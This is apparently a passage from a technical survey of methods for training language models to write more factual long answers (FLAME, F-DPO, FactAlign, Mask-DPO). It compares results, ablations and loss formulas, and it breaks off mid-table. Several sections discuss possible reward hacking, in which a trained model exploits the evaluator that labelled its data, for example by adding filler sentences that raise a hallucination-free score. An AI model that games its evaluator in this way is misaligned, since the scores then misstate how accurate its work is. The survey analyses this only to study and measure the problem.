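Both automatic labels are rough. The classifier reasonably labels a request for "a brief history of coffee" as fact-seeking and one for a story about a pig on the moon as not. But it also labels a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-seeking, though the algebra can hardly be checked against Wikipedia passages. The evaluator's ranking of answers by number of errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with a human ranking, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about two in three pairs of answers. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

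### Effects on accuracy and helpfulness

Helpfulness in the table is each model's win rate against the standard recipe on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied prompts, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The other columns give factual precision under FActScore on 183 biographies, 241 fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts (Alpaca Fact) and 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from the FAVA dataset.

| Training | Win rate | Biographies | Correct / false facts per biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
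|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| + helpfulness pairs (standard recipe) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| + factuality pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| + both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| + helpfulness pairs | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
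| + both (full FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Full FLAME beat the standard recipe by 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on Alpaca Fact and 6.0 on FAVA, and its win rate was nearly the same. The new fine-tuning data contributed more than the factuality pairs on biographies (4.0 points against 2.6 when each was used alone), but less on the other two sets.

The helpfulness result is less certain. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain on biographies with substitute reward models and a different judge, but their version of FLAME won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

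Lin and colleagues say that factuality-only training, which resembles FactTune, harms instruction following. The table supports a weaker claim, since factuality pairs alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, although helpfulness pairs raised it much further.

FLAME also did not restore the model's accuracy to its level before assistant training. Given five example biographies in its prompt, the pre-trained model reached 53.1%, with 15.3 correct and 13.5 false facts per biography. FLAME's biographies contain far more of both, so part of the drop after standard fine-tuning may come from longer answers rather than from unfamiliar facts in the human-written answers. FLAME made little difference on short-answer tests. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA showed no clear trend, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%.

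Sorting the prompts mattered in both stages. When Lin and colleagues mixed human and model-written answers for every prompt during fine-tuning, the win rate against standard fine-tuning fell from 51.2% to 47.6%, and precision on biographies fell from 49.5% to 48.4%. In DPO ablations that started from the standard fine-tuned model, building factuality pairs for all prompts raised precision from 45.0% to 46.8% but cut the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Precision fell to 42.9% when they skipped sentences that seemed to need no fact-check, such as "Of course", probably because the model often misjudged which sentences to skip.

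### When the two kinds of pair disagree

Both kinds of pair come from the same four answers, so they can give opposite instructions. Suppose two of the answers to a request for Ilona Varga's biography look like this:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long | 12 of 20 | 60% | 4.0 |
| B, short | 6 of 6 | 100% | 3.6 |

If these are also the extremes on both scores, the helpfulness pair prefers A and the factuality pair prefers B. Write d for A's implicit reward minus B's. With equal weights, the two DPO losses add up to

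$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

This sum is smallest at d = 0, where training starts, so the two pairs cancel out and the model learns nothing from either. In practice the weights may differ. If training draws half its pairs from each set, each factuality pair comes up about 4.4 times as often as each helpfulness pair, and the model would learn to prefer B.

FLAME's 0.5 limit on the difference in helpfulness scores removes pairs in which the more accurate answer is much less helpful, but it keeps this pair, whose scores differ by only 0.4. It also removes pairs in which the more accurate answer is much more helpful, so the remaining pairs come closer to comparing accuracy alone.

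The two kinds of pair also have opposite effects on length. Compared with standard fine-tuning, helpfulness pairs made biographies 22% longer on average, factuality pairs about 5% shorter, and the combination 14% longer. Ideally, length would depend on how much the model knows about the subject, and two examples suggest that FLAME moves in that direction. It wrote a detailed, mostly correct biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung, but a fairly short one of the lesser-known Marianne McAndrew, for whom the standard recipe produced a long text with many errors.

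A developer can also merge the helpfulness and precision scores before choosing the pairs. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by helpfulness plus five times precision, where the factor of five puts the two scores on similar scales. Precision on biographies was 45.1% and the win rate was 50.1%, close to the results with separate scores (44.9% and 51.7%). PPO could use the combined score directly as its reward.

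### Correcting existing preference labels (F-DPO)

FLAME leaves the helpfulness pairs as they are, even when the preferred answer is less accurate. F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues introduced in January 2026, changes some of the preference labels. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer in a general preference dataset as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO makes the factual one preferred. For example, if raters preferred an answer that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO would reverse that preference.

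The second change is a margin in the loss. In the notation used earlier for DPO,

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

After the swaps, Δh is 0 when both answers have the same label, and the loss is ordinary DPO. When only the preferred answer is factual, Δh is 1, and that answer must lead by an extra βλ to reach the same loss.

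Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, the margin is 10. Ordinary DPO gives a pair a gradient weight of 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the preferred answer leads by 3. With the margin, the weight is almost 1 at both points, so training pushes the two answers apart for much longer. The weight cannot exceed 1, which may be why values of λ above 100 brought little gain.

The training set had 45,000 pairs, including synthetic ones in which a language model inserted two or three errors into a correct answer. In 20,000 pairs only the preferred answer was factual, in 15,000 both were, and in 10,000 neither was. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, on held-out prompts from the same data and on AlpacaEval.

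| Model | Held-out: untrained | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: untrained | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
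| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On held-out prompts, F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than DPO for every model, and a lower rate than the untrained model for all but Gemma 2 2B. On AlpacaEval, the gains over the untrained models mostly disappeared, and Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, got worse. Hallucination rates on AlpacaEval were already low, partly because the judge is instructed not to be harsh and only scores below 5 out of 10 count as hallucinations. Helpfulness scores on AlpacaEval hardly changed for most models.

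GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and these scores, and it applied a broad notion of factuality. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption and 9 to a refusal. Some of the held-out improvement may therefore reflect more refusals. Results were more encouraging on TruthfulQA's questions with a single correct option, which were scored without this judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

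In ablations on five models, the margin usually helped more than the swaps. For Qwen3-8B, swaps alone lowered the held-out rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which did slightly better with swaps alone than with both. The margin may work without swaps because Δh is −1 for a pair in the wrong order. The loss for that pair is then close to zero from the start, so it has almost no effect on training.

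F-DPO needs less labelling than claim-level methods because it uses only one label per answer, but that label doesn't show how much of the answer is wrong. The first Varga biography, with two false sentences out of five, counts as hallucinated, and so would a version with five false sentences. If the original raters preferred the worse version, F-DPO keeps their preference. When answers are long, both answers in a pair are likely to be labelled hallucinated often, since most long answers contain at least one error and the labelling prompt also treats vague, incomplete or unverifiable statements as hallucinations.

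## Sentence labels without pairs (FactAlign)

F-DPO labels only whole answers, whereas *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also labels every sentence. It trains directly on these labels rather than on preference pairs, using a sentence-level version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that needs only a prompt, an output and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". The idea comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. In KTO, the outcome is r, the log ratio from the DPO loss:

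$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

- z₀ is the reference point, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.
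- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. λ_y is whichever of the two applies, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero.
- β controls how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z₀.

Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1 and z₀ is 0. Every example starts with a loss of 0.5. If training raises the log probability of a desirable output by 2, its loss falls to 0.450. But if z₀ has also risen to 2, the loss is back at 0.5, so making outputs in general more likely does not reduce it. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the output for a different prompt, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero.

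KTO's gradient is largest when r is near z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction, so a "desirable" output that the policy has already made very unlikely has little effect on training. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means that KTO can fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples. DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that only appear misranked because of a labelling error.

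Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference data into single labelled outputs and found that KTO trained on them matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Desirable and undesirable outputs do not need to be equally common. With Llama 7B, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable outputs and gave the rest more weight. *Bathys* (2026), which presents a family of search agents, compared KTO with DPO on data from the same pool and chose KTO because it gave a better and more stable model, but notes that the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the data format.

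### From answers to sentences

A preference pair has to compare two continuations of the same text. Two sampled biographies of Ilona Varga share a prompt, but once their first sentences differ, their second sentences continue different texts and no longer form a proper pair. To get sentence pairs, a developer would have to stop after each sentence and sample several alternatives. According to *PIPA* (2025), Step-DPO, a pairwise method for reasoning steps, originally needed such branching data. With KTO, the developer can label the sentences the model has already written.

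Because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, the log ratio splits into one part for each of its n sentences:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Huang and Chen apply the KTO value function once to the whole sum and once to each r_i. For a single answer, the loss is

$$L = \big[\lambda_y - v(r)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\lambda_i - v_f(r_i)\big]$$

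The first term is ordinary KTO. The second, called fKTO, treats each sentence as an output and everything before it as the prompt. The function v_f has the same form as v but uses a β of 0.5 instead of 0.1, because a sentence's log ratio tends to be smaller than a whole answer's. The weight λ is 2.

The whole answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. A sentence is desirable only if the evaluator supports all of its claims. The table below shows the labels these rules give for the short biography of Varga with the wrong doctorate date. The last three columns show how strongly each part of the loss pushes the sentence's log probability up or down at the first training step, assuming λ_D and λ_U are both 1.

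| Sentence | Supported claims | Label | From the answer label | From the sentence label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. | 2 of 2 | Desirable | −0.025 | +0.083 | +0.058 |
| She earned her doctorate in Prague in 1931. | 1 of 2 | Undesirable | −0.025 | −0.083 | −0.108 |
| Her main work was a catalogue of Carpathian mosses. | 1 of 1 | Desirable | −0.025 | +0.083 | +0.058 |

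The whole answer is undesirable because it is short. Four of its five claims are supported, which gives a precision of 0.8, but its recall against a target of 100 is only 0.04, so its F1@100 is about 0.08. To exceed 0.75, an answer with no errors needs at least 61 claims, and one with 80% precision needs 89.

In this example the sentence labels outweigh the answer label, so training reinforces the two true sentences. The sentence labels have less effect in longer answers, because the sentence term is an average and each sentence's share of it shrinks as n grows. With these settings, the two kinds of label have equal effect at ten sentences. In a desirable answer of 20 sentences, training at first makes even an unsupported sentence more likely, though only a third as strongly as a supported one. The balance should later shift toward the sentence labels, because the log ratio of the whole answer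 grows faster than that of any sentence, so the answer term's gradient fades sooner.

Requiring support for every claim also makes the sentence labels sensitive to evaluator errors. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of one another, a fully true sentence with four claims has about a one in three chance of being labelled undesirable, compared with one in ten for a true sentence with one claim. The rule therefore favours sentences that make fewer claims.

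The released Llama 3 model may have been trained with a looser rule. Its Hugging Face model card, *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, lists a training dataset whose title suggests thresholds of 0.8 for answers and 0.5 for sentences. The card also logs about 30 desirable sentences for every 7 undesirable ones. By the end of the logged run, the average log probability had fallen by 0.69 for desirable sentences and 1.05 for undesirable ones. Ideally, it would fall only for undesirable sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues associate a decline in both with too high a learning rate.

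### Three rounds of new answers

To keep the labelled answers close to what the current policy writes, Huang and Chen repeat the whole process three times:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 30 new questions on each of LongFact's 38 topics, 1,140 in all. Each asks in general terms about one specific thing, such as a person, place, event or company.
2. The current model answers them.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the answers into claims and checks each claim against passages from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, with up to two searches per claim.
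4. The labelled answers join the training data, and the model trains on them for one epoch.

This is a compromise between DPO's fixed dataset and fully on-policy training. Training for several epochs on the same answers gave worse results than a single epoch.

FactAlign also trains on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose pairs it splits into desirable and undesirable answers. These answers have no sentence labels, so they affect only the first term of the loss.

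### Longer answers at similar precision

Huang and Chen trained three models with FactAlign: Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 8B. They first fine-tuned Gemma 2B on instructions themselves, while the developers of the other two had already trained them as assistants. The test questions came from LongFact, with an added request for as much detail as possible. The evaluator followed SAFE but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the value before and after FactAlign training.

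| Measure | Gemma 2B | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: F1@100 | 61.74 → 86.51 | 66.91 → 82.31 | 79.98 → 87.32 |
| LongFact: precision | 77.41 → 79.59 | 74.41 → 78.29 | 71.89 → 78.46 |
| LongFact: claims per answer | 66.8 → 135.1 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 121.5 → 132.6 |
| Biographies: precision | 57.02 → 59.77 | 58.33 → 61.21 | 54.96 → 62.84 |
| Biographies: claims per answer | 27.4 → 51.7 | 36.7 → 49.6 | 50.6 → 55.7 |
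| MT-Bench | 4.41 → 5.70 | 6.58 → 6.63 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's F1@100 rose by almost 25 points after training, mostly because its answers contained twice as many claims. If the number of claims had stayed the same, the improvement in precision would have added less than two points. Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that supported claims per answer rose from roughly 52 to 108, while unsupported claims also nearly doubled, from roughly 15 to 28.

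Keeping precision steady at that length is still an achievement. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers usually have lower precision, mainly because models exhaust their knowledge.

The results for Llama 3 are better evidence of improved accuracy. Its answers were already long, and precision rose by 6.6 points while the estimated number of unsupported claims fell from 34 to 29. In Chen and colleagues' tests of ACPO, FactAlign also raised Llama 3's precision on LongFact without making its answers longer. Scores on biographies also improved, by nearly 8 points for Llama 3 and just under 3 for each of the other two models.

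F1@100 can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had 89.25% precision but averaged only 52 claims, so it scored 61.59, far below the trained Gemma model. In Huang and Chen's results on biographies, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.79% precision and their Gemma model had 59.77%, although they write that Gemma also beats GPT-3.5 Turbo there.

A sample answer in FactAlign, about the Hague Conventions, raises doubts about the evaluator. The trained Gemma model's answer has 65 claims and an F1@100 of 78.9, which is about the highest score possible with that many claims, so the evaluator must have accepted nearly all of them. Yet the answer lists a 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants", which does not exist. The evaluator either accepted this treaty or failed to extract it as a claim. The answer also cites the conflict in Bosnia twice as an example of the same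 convention's use, and a repeated claim can count twice toward recall.

Huang and Chen's printed formula defines recall as the total number of claims divided by K, capped at 1, so it counts unsupported claims too. The standard formula, given in *FactCorrector* (2026), counts only supported claims and fits the published averages better. For the untrained Gemma model, the standard formula gives an F1@100 of about 62 and the printed one about 72, while the reported score is 61.74. For untrained Phi-3, they give about 67 and 78, and the reported score is 66.91. The printed formula is therefore probably a misprint.

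### What each component contributes

Huang and Chen tested FactAlign's components on Gemma. The full method scored 86.51 with three rounds and 77.10 with one. Every variant that removed a component used one round, so its score should be compared with 77.10.

| Version | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.74 | 77.41 |
| Full method, three rounds | 86.51 | 79.59 |
| One round | 77.10 | 78.44 |
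| One round, no sentence loss | 73.12 | 73.27 |
| One round, no general data | 61.33 | 65.72 |
| One round, no factuality data | 68.86 | 69.93 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers only | 68.33 | 77.86 |

The second and third rounds raised F1@100 by 9.4 points but precision by only about one point, so most of the later improvement again came from longer answers. Those rounds also used new questions and more labelled data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from sampling the current model.

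Removing the sentence loss lowered F1@100 by 4 points and precision by over 5, leaving precision below its level before training. Judging from the averages, both versions wrote roughly 100 claims per answer. The whole-answer label seems to have been enough to make Gemma write more, while the sentence labels kept the additional claims accurate. However, the sentence loss sometimes made training unstable. Huang and Chen suspect this was because the general dataset was much larger than the set of labelled sentences.

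Evidence from mathematics on the same two-part loss is mixed. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to solutions with a label for each step and another for the final answer, and reports that accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. *PIPA* reports no improvement from the Step-KTO loss in its own experiments.

General preference data were just as important in FactAlign. Training on them alone raised F1@100 by 7 points but lowered precision by more than 7, as one would expect from data that reward longer answers. Without them, Gemma overfitted and often repeated itself, and its F1@100 ended slightly below where it started. Amatya and colleagues also saw no improvement when they retrained Gemma without the general data.

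Fine-tuning only on selected good answers left precision almost unchanged and raised F1@100 much less than one round of FactAlign did. This suggests that the undesirable examples helped, although the fine-tuned version also lacked the general data.

The answer threshold moderately affected F1@100. After one round, the score was 77.10 with a threshold of 0.75, where about half of the answers counted as desirable, compared with 74.32 at 0.65 and 73.66 at 0.85. Huang and Chen also labelled some answers by precision alone and others by recall alone. A larger share of precision labels raised precision and lowered recall, so a developer can adjust the mix to favour accuracy or detail.

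### Seen and unseen topics

The main test used new questions on the same 38 topics as the training data. To test transfer, Huang and Chen split the topics in half and took factuality data from only 19 of them. The scores are F1@100 for Gemma.

| Training | 19 seen topics | 19 unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.97 | 61.36 |
| General data only | 69.45 | 68.23 |
| General data and factuality data on seen topics | 76.49 | 72.23 |

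The model improved by 14.5 points on seen topics and 10.9 on unseen ones. General data alone accounted for about 7 points of each gain. The factuality data added another 7 points on seen topics and 4 on unseen ones, so a little over half of their effect carried over to unseen topics.

This is a mild distribution shift because only the subject matter changed. The same prompt template produced the questions for all 38 topics, every question asked for an open description of one specific thing, and the same kind of evaluator supplied the training labels and the test scores. Huang and Chen acknowledge using only questions about single objects and suggest extending the method to more varied requests. They report only F1@100 for this test, not precision or the number of claims. Some of the gain on unseen topics may therefore come from a general tendency to write longer answers, which would raise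 the score on any topic where precision did not fall too far.

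## Preference pairs with misleading sentences masked (Mask-DPO)

Huang and Chen dropped preference pairs to train on single sentences. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs and uses sentence labels to choose which parts of each answer enter the loss. Training raises the probability of only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of only the hallucinated sentences in the rejected one.

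### The DPO loss, sentence by sentence

DPO's log ratio splits into sentences just as KTO's does in FactAlign. If r_i is the log ratio for sentence i, given the prompt and the sentences before it, the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid is

$$s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)=\beta\Big(\sum_i r_i^w-\sum_j r_j^l\Big)$$

Ordinary DPO rewards every sentence in the preferred answer and penalizes every sentence in the rejected one, even when a preferred sentence is false or a rejected one is true. This problem is absent only when the preferred answer is entirely correct and the rejected answer is entirely false.

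Mask-DPO deletes the offending terms. An evaluator gives each sentence a label a, which is 0 if the sentence is free of hallucination and 1 if it is not. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)\big],\qquad M_w=\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i^w=0)\,r_i^w,\qquad M_l=\sum_j \mathbb{1}(a_j^l=1)\,r_j^l$$

The table compares the two losses on two biographies of Ilona Varga, with β = 0.1 and correct labels. The "push" columns show how strongly each loss moves a sentence's log probability at the first training step. The last column gives invented log ratios from later in training.

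| Sentence | Label | Push, DPO | Push, Mask-DPO | Later log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred:** Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. | True | +0.05 | +0.05 | +1 |
| She grew up in Szeged. | True | +0.05 | +0.05 | +1 |
| She took her doctorate in Vienna. | False | +0.05 | 0 | +2 |
| Her main work was a catalogue of Carpathian mosses. | True | +0.05 | +0.05 | +1 |
| **Rejected:** Ilona Varga was a Hungarian chemist. | False | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |
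| She grew up in Budapest. | False | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |
| She took her doctorate in Prague. | True | −0.05 | 0 | −2 |
| She won the Kossuth Prize. | False | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |

With these log ratios, the sigmoid's argument in ordinary DPO is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.0, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. Two fifths of that argument comes from making "Vienna" more likely and "Prague" less likely. The masked loss excludes both changes, so its argument is 0.1 × (3 + 3) = 0.6 and its loss is 0.437. Its gradient on the other six sentences is therefore larger than in ordinary DPO.

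Masking excludes the misleading sentences from the loss but does not correct them. It neither penalizes "Vienna" nor rewards "Prague", whereas FactAlign's sentence term would do both. The masked sentences also remain in the context for later sentences, so the model learns to write about the mosses after a sentence that names the wrong city. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which trains models that describe images, criticizes Mask-DPO for this. In its own experiments, the choice of context strongly affected the result even though the context was excluded from the loss.

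Masking also changes how the loss treats text that the two answers share. If both biographies opened with the same true sentence, its two log ratios would cancel in ordinary DPO. Under Mask-DPO, only the preferred copy counts, so training makes the sentence more likely. That seems harmless for a true sentence, but hard masks can have side effects. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of sycophancy in clinical dialogues about autism, removed from the preference loss all tokens that the two answers shared. One benchmark score fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive. That mask selected tokens by overlap rather than truth, so Mask-DPO may not have the same side effects.

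Sentences are still a fairly coarse unit, because one wrong detail makes the entire sentence count as hallucinated. The loss would work equally well with labels for clauses or phrases, but Gu and colleagues knew of no evaluator that could supply them. BALTO's evaluator later produced similar labels for answers based on supplied documents.

### Sampling, scoring and filtering the pairs

The training set contains 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and the starting model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Gu and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

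1. The model writes 32 answers to each question, at a temperature of 0.8.
2. ANAH-v2, the evaluator that Gu and colleagues had trained in 2024, labels each sentence against a reference document.
3. Each answer's score is the share of its sentences that are free of hallucination.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
5. A filter discards a pair if the two answers are identical, if the preferred answer has no correct sentence, or if the rejected answer has no hallucinated one.

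The last two filters keep the mask from leaving one side of a pair empty. The model then trains on the remaining pairs for three epochs.

Even the best of 32 answers usually contains errors. On the test questions, the untrained model's best answer out of 32 scored 76.3% on average. If the training questions are about as hard, roughly a quarter of the sentences in the preferred answers are hallucinated, and ordinary DPO would reinforce those sentences too.

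The answers also have to differ enough for the comparison to be useful. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 gave a final score of 65.3%, compared with 76.0% at 0.75, 77.5% at 0.8 and 74.2% at 1.0. At a low temperature, the best and worst answers are probably too similar.

Two features of the score may affect what the model learns. It doesn't measure how much information an answer gives, and it counts sentences that ANAH-v2 labels "no fact" as free of hallucination, so filler can raise the score. An answer with two true and two false sentences scores 50%, but adding "Here are some key facts" and "I hope this helps" raises it to 67%. The mask keeps such sentences in the preferred answer, so training reinforces them.

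A published example fits this concern. Before training, the model described a hei-tiki as a greenstone pendant that Māori women traditionally wore, and the reference document supports both details. After training, its answer mentioned neither the stone nor the women. It included the phrase "Here are some key facts about hei-tiki", a summary that repeated earlier points, and a closing line hoping the answer had helped.

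### Results under two evaluators

Gu and colleagues tested the model on 183 biographies and on 177 questions from the same dataset, covering topics that were not in the training set. They scored both sets with FActScore and the 177 questions also with ANAH-v2. The FActScore columns give the average number of correct and false facts per answer, followed by factual precision. The two Llama models without further training are the assistant versions.

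| Model | In-domain, ANAH-v2 | In-domain, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 49.19% | 5.95 / 21.29, 19.43% | 16.83 / 31.57, 30.29% |
| + FactTune | 56.83% | 7.45 / 23.08, 22.67% | 15.93 / 23.97, 37.97% |
| + Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 5.90 / 18.59, 25.56% | 12.16 / 15.24, 39.39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 53.44% | 6.81 / 22.17, 21.92% | 23.58 / 31.59, 40.47% |

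On the in-domain test, Mask-DPO raised the score by 28 points when measured by ANAH-v2, which also made the training labels, but by only 6 when measured by FActScore. After training, there were 66% fewer hallucinated sentences under ANAH-v2, but only 13% fewer false facts under FActScore, with about the same number of correct ones.

Gu and colleagues take the improvement under both evaluators as a sign that the model had not seriously exploited ANAH-v2, though they acknowledge that some reward hacking remains possible. The evaluators' scales differ, so equal gains were unlikely, but the in-domain scores of the study's nine untrained models offer a rough conversion. A straight line through those scores rises by about 0.45 FActScore points for each ANAH-v2 point. Mask-DPO's gain of 28 ANAH-v2 points should therefore correspond to about 13 FActScore points, twice what it achieved. FactTune's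 gains of 7.6 ANAH-v2 points and 3.2 FActScore points fall close to the line. The estimate for Mask-DPO extends the line well beyond the untrained models' scores, but it suggests that a good part of Mask-DPO's in-domain gain is specific to ANAH-v2.

On biographies, Mask-DPO raised precision by 9 points, while the number of correct facts fell by 28% and false ones by 52%. The model made fewer mistakes largely by making fewer claims. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had similar precision with almost twice as many correct facts. FactTune came within 1.5 points of Mask-DPO's precision and kept 31% more correct facts.

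With VeriScore's target of 26 for biographies, F1@K calculated from the averages in the table is about 0.41 for the untrained model, 0.43 for Mask-DPO and 0.47 for FactTune. FactTune has an advantage here because FActScore also ranked its training pairs. Even so, these results don't establish that Mask-DPO is better than FactTune outside its training domain. Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model in 2026 but tested five other methods, so their results don't provide independent evidence.

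Gu and colleagues also checked for side effects. Scores rose on GSM8K (from 84.9% to 86.2%) and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (26.8% to 31.8%), but fell slightly on two coding benchmarks and by 5 points on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark than GSM8K (52.7% to 47.7%). To assess writing quality, the researchers measured the answers' perplexity under GPT-2, an old and small language model. The average fell from 44.2 to 34.9, meaning that the text became more predictable to GPT-2. They interpreted this as a sign of better quality, but stock phrases and repetition would also lower perplexity.

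### What the mask, the evaluator and the source of answers contribute

Gu and colleagues varied one part of the recipe at a time and scored the results on the in-domain test.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore (FactTune) | 56.83 | 22.67 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 |
| Mask-DPO, answers from InternLM2 7B | 59.43 | 21.33 |
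| Mask-DPO, documents for the preferred side only | 39.43 | 16.16 |

The mask added 9.1 points under ANAH-v2 and 2.1 under FActScore, about a third of the total gain in each case. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs produced the rest. The agreement between the evaluators is good evidence that the mask itself helps. However, Gu and colleagues did not report this comparison for biographies, so we don't know how much the mask helps there.

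Training on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 instead of FActScore raised the score by 11.6 points under ANAH-v2 and by 0.8 points under FActScore. Gu and colleagues argue that improvement under both evaluators rules out reward hacking. The argument has some force, since one would expect pairs ranked by FActScore to give the higher score under FActScore. But a lead of 0.8 points is small, and the paper gives averages over five repetitions without their spread. ANAH-v2 may rank answers better partly because it has a reference document for each question in this dataset.

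When the training answers came from a different model, InternLM2 7B, the improvement under ANAH-v2 was about 10 points instead of 28. This is further evidence for training a model on its own answers. Masking can't correct the mismatch because it only removes sentences, without making the rest resemble what Llama would write.

Giving Llama the reference document when it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, left the final model worse than the untrained one under both evaluators. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their pilot study for FLAME. Gu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the difference between the prompts for the preferred and rejected answers. Across the 177 test answers, correct sentences rose from 461 to 877, but hallucinated ones rose from 476 to 1,347. The model had learned to write answers as long as those written with the document. The mask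 doesn't prevent this because it tests whether a sentence is true, not whether the model could have written it without the document, and most sentences written from the document would pass.

Other changes to DPO scored lower than masking when evaluated with ANAH-v2. TDPO and DPOP scored 71.0% and 67.1%, close to ordinary DPO. SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate a reward for each token, scored only 58.5%, perhaps because that model was not trained on this task. A version of FLAME built on the same training questions reached 63.0%.

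### More topics or more questions

A developer with a limited budget for labelling can either cover more topics or ask more questions about each one. Gu and colleagues compared the two choices, using only ANAH-v2 to score the results.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04 (894 topics) | 69.03 (one question) |
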